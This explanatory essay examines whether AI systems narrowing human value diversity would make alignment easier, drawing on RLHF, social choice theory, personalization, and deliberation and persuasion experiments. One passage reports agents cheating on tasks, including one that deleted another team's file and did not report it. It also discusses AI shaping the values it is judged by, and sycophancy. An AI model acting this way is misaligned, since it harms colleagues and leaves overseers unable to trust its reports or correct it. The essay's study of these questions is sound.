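# Could AI systems make alignment easier by narrowing the diversity of human values?

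## What the alignment target is, and how AI could change it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the values or preferences they are supposed to serve, which are called the *alignment target*. Setting a target is difficult partly because people disagree about what is good, right or important, so a system that acts on one person's values will often act against another's. The extent of these differences is called *value diversity*.

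Engineers mostly treat the diversity of human values as given, but AI systems may be changing it. Chatbots and writing assistants built on large language models, which learn from text to produce text, help people draft letters, look up facts and think through personal decisions. Recommender systems choose which posts, songs, videos or products a person sees. If such systems drew people's values closer together, one of the hard parts of alignment would become easier even if the AI itself did not improve. Judging whether this is happening, and whether it is desirable, requires several distinctions that are easy to blur.

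### The two tasks of alignment

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides alignment into a normative task, deciding what values or principles a system should have, and a technical task, building the system so that it reliably acts on them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to give up a job abroad to look after her father. The normative task is to decide how much weight the chatbot should give to family duty and how much to her own ambitions. The technical task is to get the chatbot to apply that weighting in her conversation and in millions of others that nobody foresaw.

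Value diversity bears mainly on the normative task. Families and countries differ over what a daughter owes her father, and engineering skill will not settle that disagreement. The technical task can go wrong even when everyone agrees on what the AI should do. Gabriel describes an AI agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It learned to score highly by going round in circles and never finished the race.

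The two tasks are not fully separate. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical task first and add whatever values they like afterwards, because current training methods maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories that recommend maximising something, such as happiness, better than theories based on rights. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that separating the tasks hides how they interact. Agreement among people might therefore also help a little with the technical task, for example by making training data more consistent.

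Gabriel lists several possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's choices show), ideal preferences (what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly), interests and values. AI could narrow one of these without changing another. For example, people might come to click on the same things while still wanting, on reflection, quite different lives. The literature is often vague about what kind of thing the target is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that research on value alignment rarely tries to define values.

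### How companies set the target, and how it could move

Much of the target for today's language models comes from people's choices between answers, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied this method to an early chatbot-like system. Hired labellers first wrote examples of good answers, which the team trained the model to imitate. The labellers then ranked several answers to the same request. From rankings on about 33,000 requests, the team fitted a *reward model*, a program that scores any answer by how much the labellers would approve of it. The team then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual fitting rule ties the gap between two scores to the share of people who prefer one answer to the other. In the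 simplest case the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a split of 75 to 25 gives ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap is the same whether a quarter of the labellers firmly prefer the other answer or all of them waver and pick the favourite three times in four. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the procedure treats conflicting judgements as noisy readings of one common truth.

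The number was based on the judgements of 40 contractors hired by OpenAI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers who wrote the labelling instructions and the OpenAI customers who supplied most of the requests also shaped the result. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody can train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooling many people's comparisons does not uncover a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on whom the company asked and how it combined their answers.

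Companies now also write down part of the target. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents a public document on how the company's models should behave. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues read it as an effort to give Claude the values Anthropic wants it to have. In this case, the developer's own values enter the target directly.

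Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that the RLHF signal is fixed when a company collects the data, while users and the world keep changing. The company can collect new data when it trains a new model, but by then its labellers may have spent years using earlier models. If those models have changed what the labellers approve of, the new data partly reflects the company's own influence.

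Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term *performative target shift* to mean that an AI system's behavior can alter the values by which people later judge it. For example, long exposure to AI may make people readier to accept AI systems that act on their own initiative. An unchanged model that once seemed presumptuous could then seem well behaved a few years later. Großmann offers this as a possibility and does not measure it. Testing whether it happens would require a way to detect changes in people's values.

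### Four things that can become more uniform

*Homogenization* is a decrease in the differences between people, or between the things they produce. Writers use the word for wording, tastes and cultural products, opinions on particular questions, and underlying values, each of which needs its own measure.

Wording is the easiest to measure. Researchers count the distinct words and phrases in a set of texts, or use software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculate how close the lists are to each other. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that use both kinds of measure, many of which find that texts become more alike when language models help produce them. The paper discusses language separately from perspective and reasoning.

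Researchers can measure the diversity of tastes and cultural products with consumption data, such as the share of all plays, views or sales that goes to the most popular items, or how much two people's purchases overlap. These figures only show what people chose from the options they had. In a town with one supermarket, everyone's shopping will look much the same, and you could learn little from their receipts about what they would have bought elsewhere.

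Surveys measure people's opinions on particular questions. If a chatbot moves every user one point in the same direction on a ten-point scale, it changes everyone's opinion but leaves the differences between their answers unchanged. An experiment can therefore show that AI persuades people without showing that it makes them more alike, which would require the spread of answers to fall.

Underlying values are the broad commitments behind many separate opinions, such as how far a person's freedom should give way to family or faith. The main tool for measuring them is the World Values Survey, whose researchers have questioned people in over 120 countries since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the 40 questions about values asked in every round, on topics such as divorce and the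 importance of obedience in children. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, which falls over time if countries are converging.

National values diverged between 1981 and 2022, with averages across 76 countries spreading apart on 27 of 40 survey questions. Between the earliest and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. This happened even though, as Jackson and Medvedev note, globalization has made the world's languages and religions more uniform and made it easier for people everywhere to eat the same foods and use the same products.

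This divergence is between country averages, which can drift apart even while people within each country grow more alike. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend within countries, as disagreement rose in some and fell in others. The divergence between countries also slowed in later rounds. The data provide almost no evidence about chatbots, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* dates the survey's seventh round to 2017–2022, with a late addition from India in 2023. The eighth round, planned for 2024 to 2026, is the first to fall wholly in the period of mass chatbot use.

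One level can change without the others. Two people with opposite views on immigration can run their letters to a newspaper through the same writing assistant and end up with the same sentence rhythms but still disagree. Someone who learns that a tax raises no money may stop supporting it but care about the poor as much as before, because the new fact changed her opinion and not her values. The line between opinions and values is blurred, since the World Values Survey also consists of answers to questions. But its answers can be read as signs of something deeper because they are correlated. Jackson and Medvedev found that two underlying dimensions accounted for about 81% of the variation between countries on all 40 questions.

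### Narrow models and narrowed people

Much of what passes for evidence of homogenization also shows only that models are narrow, meaning that their answers vary less than people's would, and not that the differences among people have shrunk. Evidence about models is far easier to gather, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times in an afternoon.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared how people and models corrected the grammar of a note containing Pittsburgh dialect words such as "yinz". People kept the dialect 76% of the time. Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 never kept it, Llama 3 kept it 6% of the time, and three other models kept it at least 70% of the time. Some models were thus much narrower than the human editors, but this is not evidence that people in Pittsburgh stopped using the dialect.

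Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which was designed for people. The answers are evidence about the values Claude expresses, but they don't show what its users believe. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses "value homogenization" for the risk that models reinforce dominant norms and push other values aside. This also starts as a claim about models.

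A model that expresses a narrow range of values could also narrow the values of its users. Many people would have to use it, and it would have to change the values they hold, not just what they type. Those changes would also have to last and bring people closer together. Tomašev and colleagues show in a mathematical model that if developers give every assistant the same fixed values, and assistants influence their users, then users drift towards a common point even if they never speak to one another. They assume the influence, however, so their result is not evidence that it exists. Language models are also prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them, which could work against convergence by leaving each user more settled in the views they already had. Studies that follow users for years would help to settle the matter. Sourati and colleagues list the lack of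 long-term studies on users' reasoning and memory among the field's open questions.

### The question and four answers to it

The question is whether AI narrows people's values, and whether such narrowing would make alignment easier in a sense worth having. "Easier" is ambiguous because an AI system that wins more approval from its users may have improved or may have changed the users, just as a school can raise its pass rate by teaching better or by persuading the examiners to expect less.

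One view is that less disagreement makes the target easier to hit, because a single score or constitution would misrepresent fewer people. A second is that convergence, meaning people's values becoming more alike, can be moral progress, as it was when societies came to agree that slavery was wrong. A third is that convergence caused by AI is *capture*, meaning that the system or its makers have shaped the values used to judge the system, so a good result is weak evidence of alignment. A fourth is that disagreement should be kept. Gardels argues in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that no one conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples, and that alignment has to begin by recognising this.

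Unlike most of these views, the view that agreement makes the target easier to hit is mostly an implication of technical results, and few if any people advocate it as a policy. The researchers whose work implies it tend to propose changing AI systems rather than human values. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, concluded that no system could suit everyone and suggested building models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

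## The view that less disagreement makes the target easier to hit

Suppose an AI system has to follow one policy for everybody, but half the population wants a policy at +1 on some scale and the other half wants −1. The scale might run from always putting a person's own ambitions first to always putting family duty first. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the system's policy and the one they want. If the system's policy is *a*, the average loss is ½(*a* − 1)² + ½(*a* + 1)² = *a*² + 1. The best choice is *a* = 0, which gives nobody the policy they wanted and leaves an average loss of 1 that better engineering cannot reduce.

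If the two groups then move to +0.5 and −0.5, the average loss becomes *a*² + 0.25. The best policy is still 0, and the lowest possible loss falls to a quarter of what it was, even though nobody has improved the system.

The same split holds for any population when loss is squared distance. The average loss equals the squared distance between the policy and the population's mean, plus the population's variance, which is the average squared distance of people from that mean. Better training can shrink the first term by moving the policy closer to the mean, but the average loss stays at or above the current variance unless people change or the system stops giving everyone the same policy.

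The size of the gain depends on how one measures loss. If loss is plain distance, halving the gap between the groups halves the floor, from 1 to 0.5. Under both rules, the floor reaches zero when everyone wants the same thing, wherever on the scale that is. The calculation also judges the outcome by the values people hold after they have moved, and those who see such convergence as capture dispute that standard.

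The average loss can be low even when a minority bears most of it. If 90% of people want +1 and 10% want −1, the best single policy is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.36. Each member of the majority loses 0.04, while each member of the minority loses 3.24, or 81 times as much.

### What a single reward model loses

In RLHF, developers fit one reward model to many people's choices between answers rather than averaging people's positions on a line, so disagreement causes different problems. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early proof that one reward model cannot serve every group perfectly. The paper measures the diversity between two groups by how differently they choose. If 80% of one group and 30% of another prefer the first of two answers, the distance between the groups on that pair is 0.5.

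Their theorem compares a model trained on everyone's feedback with one trained for a single group, scoring both by that group's preferences. The shared model falls short by at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of the other groups. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. A shared model therefore serves a group worse the more unusual the group is and the smaller its share of the data. The proof assumes that each group's choices follow the usual log-odds rule, that there is enough data to remove sampling error, and that the reward depends on measurable features of an answer that stay within fixed limits.

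Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated this with film reviews. Most of their simulated labellers preferred positive text regardless of length, while a minority preferred short text regardless of tone. The model trained on the pooled choices wrote very positive text but did not learn to keep it short, even though a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups.

The theorem sets a minimum for the gap. Narrowing the differences between the groups' preferences lowers that minimum in proportion, but the actual gap may be larger. As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed fitting several reward models and training the language model to raise the score of whichever group was worst off.

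Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a problem with that remedy. People's choices show how much more they like one answer than another, but not how satisfied they are overall. Adding ten points to every score in a group's reward model would leave its predicted choices unchanged, yet the group might no longer count as the worst off. They proved that, under weak technical conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, possibly with a constant added, avoids this kind of ambiguity. The plain average is the natural choice, since any other weighting counts some people more than others.

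Standard training does not find the average preference either. Suppose half the labellers prefer answer A to answer B by 4 points of reward, and the other half prefer B by 2. On average, A is better by 1 point, and if everyone had that preference, they would choose A 73% of the time. The mixed population chooses A only 55% of the time, because one half picks it 98% of the time and the other half 12%. A reward model fitted to these choices would estimate the gap at 0.2 points. If the two halves move closer, so that one prefers A by 2 points and the other is indifferent, the average is still 1 point, but people choose A 69% of the time and the fitted gap rises to 0.8. The reward model's error falls from 0.8 points to 0.2 only because the labellers have become more alike. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a similar general result from 2025,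 in which pooling people's choices introduces a discrepancy that depends on how widely their preferences are dispersed.

Sometimes the error changes which answer wins. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader choosing between short, medium and long summaries. The first gives a long summary 4 points, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second has the reverse preferences. The third gives a medium summary 1 point and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points and medium ones average 1, so a medium summary is the worst choice overall. It still wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with either alternative, because strong and moderate preferences look almost the same in the choice data. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, would therefore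 favour the medium summary.

This is because the method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the share of comparisons an answer wins against alternatives drawn from the data. When everyone has the same preferences, the Borda count and the average reward put the answers in the same order. When people differ, the winner can depend on which alternatives the company happened to include, and more data would not remove this problem. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. Shirali and colleagues treated the four possible replies as competing answers and found that a modest change in how often each one appeared as an alternative changed the winner.

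A company can do better if it records who made each choice, but disagreement still reduces the data it can use. Shirali and colleagues designed a training method that finds the right policy when every type of person judges every pair of answers. It learns only from the pairs on which all types agree, and they proved that no method of this direct kind can use the rest. Suppose each of ten types independently favours the better answer with 80% probability. All ten would agree on about 11% of pairs. If that probability rose to 95%, they would agree on about 60%, so the same labelling budget would yield more than five times as much usable data.

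*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly a training method can serve the average user. It defines the method's *distortion* as the best average satisfaction any model could achieve, divided by the average satisfaction the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average satisfaction it could have had. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. At β = 5, a person who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one about 99% of the time.

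If everyone has the same preferences, enough comparisons reveal them and the distortion is 1. When preferences differ and each person supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, because choices carry too little information about how strongly people feel. At β = 5 the minimum is roughly 2.5, so for some population no method secures more than about 40% of the attainable satisfaction.

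RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Developers normally keep the trained model close to the version they started from, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if they select the pairs of answers in certain ways. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, and its distortion is about β/2 whatever the population. Much of the harm from disagreement therefore comes from the training method, and developers could reduce that harm without changing anyone's values.

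These are worst cases, and typical populations may fare better. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is one of the three researchers who published the original bounds, so the more pessimistic figures for RLHF should not be read as describing everyday practice.

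### Arrow's theorem and the shape of disagreement

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes training a single reward model as a hidden voting rule, which inherits the known defects of voting. The best-known result about those defects is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow required such a rule to work for any rankings people submit, to place one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and to order any two options based only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always copies one particular person's.

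Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave his marriage. The chatbot could give advice, list things to consider or refer him to a counsellor. Three equal-sized groups of users rank these responses as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Advice | Considerations | Counsellor |
| B | Considerations | Counsellor | Advice |
| C | Counsellor | Advice | Considerations |

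Two of the three groups prefer advice to considerations, two prefer considerations to a counsellor, and two prefer a counsellor to advice. Majority voting therefore produces no winner, and whichever response the developer picks, two thirds of users would prefer the same alternative.

The circle disappears if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be put in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The three responses line up naturally by how far the chatbot involves itself in the decision, from advice through considerations to a counsellor. Group C breaks the pattern because it prefers both ends to the middle. If group C ranked considerations second and advice third, considerations would beat each of the other responses by two to one.

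The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Single-peakedness excludes the combinations that cause circles.

Group C did not have to change its favourite, and still wants the counsellor as much as before. People can escape Arrow's problem by seeing a dispute in the same terms, without narrowing their differences. The two groups at +1 and −1 already have single-peaked preferences, and would still have them at +100 and −100.

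Moving people closer together also doesn't guarantee that majority preferences will be consistent. If policies vary along two dimensions, three people whose ideal policies form a triangle can produce a majority circle. Shrinking the triangle lowers the stakes, because the policies in the circle are closer together, but the circle remains. Values seem to vary along more than one dimension, since Jackson and Medvedev needed two to account for most of the differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Arrow's theorem therefore gives less support to narrowing than one might expect. It supports helping people agree on what they are disagreeing about, which public discussion might achieve without changing what anyone wants most.

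### The cost of reaching agreement

The results so far assume that people can easily report their preferences. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much agents must communicate to reach agreement. In its model, *N* agents, some human and some artificial, work on *M* tasks. They exchange messages until their estimates of how well each task is going differ by at most a small amount ε, allowing a small probability δ of failure. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so the model describes a best case.

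Nayebi proves that for some tasks every procedure needs a number of bits at least proportional to *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε), where *M* is the number of tasks and *N* is the number of agents. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because the proof adds up the bits needed for every pair of agents. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always succeeds and needs a number of messages at most proportional to *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²), where *D* is the number of situations that can arise in the largest task. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128.

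Making people more alike would not necessarily make them much easier to align with, because the proof of the minimum already assumes that all the agents start with the same beliefs about the world. They still need to communicate because each knows something the others do not. In the proof, each agent holds a private number, and they all have to agree on a quantity that depends on the sum. Similarly, two sisters with identical values may still need a long conversation to plan their father's care, because one has talked to his doctor and the other has seen his bank statements.

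Shared beliefs would reduce the work Nayebi's procedure requires. The term *MN*²*D* is the work of bringing agents with different starting beliefs to common ones, and *D* can be astronomically large in realistic tasks. But this reduction comes from similar beliefs, not similar values. All the agents in the model are trying to estimate the same objectives, so the bounds are only indirect evidence about people who want different things. Narrowing values would clearly lower the minimum only if people became so alike that one could speak for many, so that fewer agents had to be consulted.

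### When differences between users help

Differences between people can also make it easier to learn what they want. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) considers a system that knows which user made each choice and can give different users different answers. The paper describes each answer by a list of features, which might include brevity and warmth, and gives each user a weight for how much she cares about each feature. The system has to learn both the features and the weights from people's choices.

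If no user cares about warmth, the system cannot learn from their choices whether it is measuring warmth correctly, but a mistake soon shows up if some users love warm answers and others hate them. Kang's condition for fast learning is that the weights users place on features vary enough to expose any error in measuring those features that would change which answer is best. When this condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate has limited total error, however long it runs. Otherwise, the losses of every learner in a broad class grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

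Identical users can meet the condition, because it concerns only errors that would change the best answer for somebody in the current population. If all users were identical and none cared about warmth, a mistake about warmth would do them no harm, and the system could still learn everything that mattered to them from their choices. Kang shows that a wide variety of weights is enough to guarantee the condition, but such variety is not required. The result therefore does not show that narrowing would deprive the system of information it needs.

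Complete narrowing would therefore destroy information only about values that nobody still held. That loss would matter if people later changed their minds, or if the company began serving a population with different values.

Partial narrowing could do more harm to current users. Suppose the share of users who care about warmth falls from one half to one in a hundred. Those who still care about it suffer if the system gets warmth wrong, but the system now gets evidence about their preference fifty times more slowly, so they would get worse service because other users' values had converged.

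Kang's simulations do not show how large such losses would be, because they used ten users whose preferences varied across ten features, which is the favourable case. Most errors came early, and the total levelled off within the first 200,000 of 400,000 interactions.

### Errors that agreement would not fix

Narrowing lowers the variance floor but does not correct a system that misses its target. In the two-group example, suppose poor training leaves the system at +2 instead of 0. The average loss is then 4 + 1 = 5. If the groups move to +0.5 and −0.5, the loss falls only to 4.25. Moving the system to 0 without changing either group would have cut the loss to 1.

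Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives an idea of how much systems differ in this respect. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging each of 20 models' results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end, cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The estimates are imprecise, and the range for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but this uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models.

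Disagreement about values does not plausibly explain this gap. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. People who disagree about religion, taxes and the duties of daughters would agree that this was bad work. All the models also faced the same scenarios and the same standard, so the differences between them must come from how developers built and trained them.

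### Serving people differently without changing them

The variance floor exists because everyone gets the same policy. If the system can tell the two groups apart, it can follow +1 for one and −1 for the other, and the loss falls to zero without anyone changing their mind. Real groups are not uniform, so some loss would remain. If the groups are centred on +1 and −1 and the variance within each is 0.2, a single policy has a floor of 1.2, while one policy for each group lowers the floor to 0.2. A separate policy for each person would remove the floor, if the system could learn what each person wanted.

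Companies already offer simple forms of personalization. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* cites two that OpenAI added to ChatGPT: custom instructions in 2023 and a memory of earlier conversations in 2024. These fit within pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve several sets of values.

How well personalization works in practice is less clear. Kang's review cites studies in which personalized methods did better than ordinary ones, but also a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which ordinary methods often matched or beat personalized ones. Because a system has little data about any one person, it may do better by treating her as typical than by guessing how she differs. Shirali and colleagues point out that separate reward models also cost more to train and store. These are engineering problems, and the theoretical results give no reason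 to think that changing people's values would be an easier way to avoid them.

Personalization has a firmer limit when a decision affects more than one person. A woman and her brother can each have a chatbot that shares their own view of family duty. But a chatbot that tells anyone who asks how to open a locked door also affects the people who live behind such doors, and a city that uses AI to plan its bus routes cannot run a different network for each resident. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

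The technical case for narrowing is strongest for shared decisions like these. Most chatbot conversations are closer to the woman's question about her father, where the system can leave her disagreement with her brother as it is.

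## Convergence as moral progress, and the case for keeping disagreement

Even if a chatbot can serve both the woman and her brother as they are, it might be better for them to end up agreeing. People who see convergence as progress and people who want to keep disagreement differ on this even without any manipulation, and both sides can quote the same book.

### Agreement as a sign of progress

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is known mainly as a defence of dissent, but Mill also expected disagreement to shrink. He wrote that as humanity improved, the number of undisputed doctrines would keep growing, and that human well-being could almost be measured by how many important truths had become uncontested. He thought this narrowing of opinion was both inevitable and indispensable, but that it was beneficial when the opinions were true and dangerous when they were false.

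The standard example of convergence as moral progress is slavery. For most of recorded history, people in much of the world treated it as normal. Today no state recognises a legal right to own another person, and hardly anyone defends slavery in public. Few people regret the lost variety of opinion. If it would be absurd to preserve some support for slavery for the sake of diversity, then value diversity is not good in itself, and the world would be better without some of the differences that make an alignment target hard to set.

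Abolition relied heavily on force, including revolution in Haiti, civil war in the United States and the British navy's campaign against slave ships. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it was not inevitable. He gives much of the credit to a campaign that began among a small number of Quakers, and thinks slavery could have lasted far into the industrial age without it. Abolition shows that convergence can be good, but it gives little reason to expect that people will converge on good values whenever they are free to talk.

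*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) builds the hope of moral growth into a proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Extending the idea to everyone, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together", and it would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look ahead because later generations may condemn some practice that seems harmless today, as people now condemn slavery.

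This scheme weighs the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Blocking an outcome takes less agreement than steering the world towards a particular one. Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI leaves options open and waits for people to decide. While writing and revising the essay, Yudkowsky came to see the rules about degrees of agreement as features of a good society that did not have to be part of the AI's first design.

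The proposal does not require the AI to change anyone. The woman and her brother could go on disagreeing while the AI estimated whether better-informed versions of them would still disagree. This is quite different from narrowing people's actual values, but it depends on a prediction that nobody knows how to make reliably. Yudkowsky thought people should be much more modest than his imagined AI. In his view, a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept once the helper explained it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

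### Experiments in which AI brought people closer

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested on a small scale whether AI can help real people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions.

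Participants usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. Participants ranked those statements and criticised the winner, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

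In one experiment, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, but they could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average in the three main rounds of data collection. One person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first round, with similar rises in the other two.

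Reading other people's views was not enough to produce this effect. When 372 people in 75 groups rated one another's opinions without mediation, agreement did not change. Groups also converged in discussions where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that the mediation process may matter more than whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

The system also did not simply push everyone towards the majority. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. Participants' own positions still moved more often towards the majority. The majority's share grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority's grew in 20% to 26%.

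Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who all discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions, although the evidence for the last three in the table is weaker.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
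| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. People can also shift in the same direction without becoming more united. Unless many participants were neutral about asylum, the move from 39% to 51% brought the assembly as a whole closer to an even split, even if views within each small group converged. The same may be true of national pride.

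Someone who believes in progress through discussion would want evidence that participants had persuaded one another rather than been nudged by the AI. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further when the system's statements leaned to one side, and found no significant link. The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so a modest effect remains possible. They measured opinions only immediately before and after each session, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

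Critics have focused on the mediator's authority. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood the choices behind it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes one choice in an earlier version, which could combine preferences by weighing everyone equally or by considering only the most dissatisfied person. It also warns that such a system may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design gives humans a secondary role in their own deliberation.

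A second group of experiments concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence that addressed their reasons, while others talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. Confidence fell by about 20% among those who discussed their theory, and the effect was still there two months later. Their belief in other conspiracy theories also fell.

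*Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and again show a drop of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

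The dialogues would be a poor example of progress if they changed minds through flattery or deference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect survived when they told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* adds that the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI.

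The dialogues therefore look much more like argument than manipulation, but they mostly change beliefs about facts, which can leave people's values unchanged. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud and found that arguments tailored to participants' values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information.

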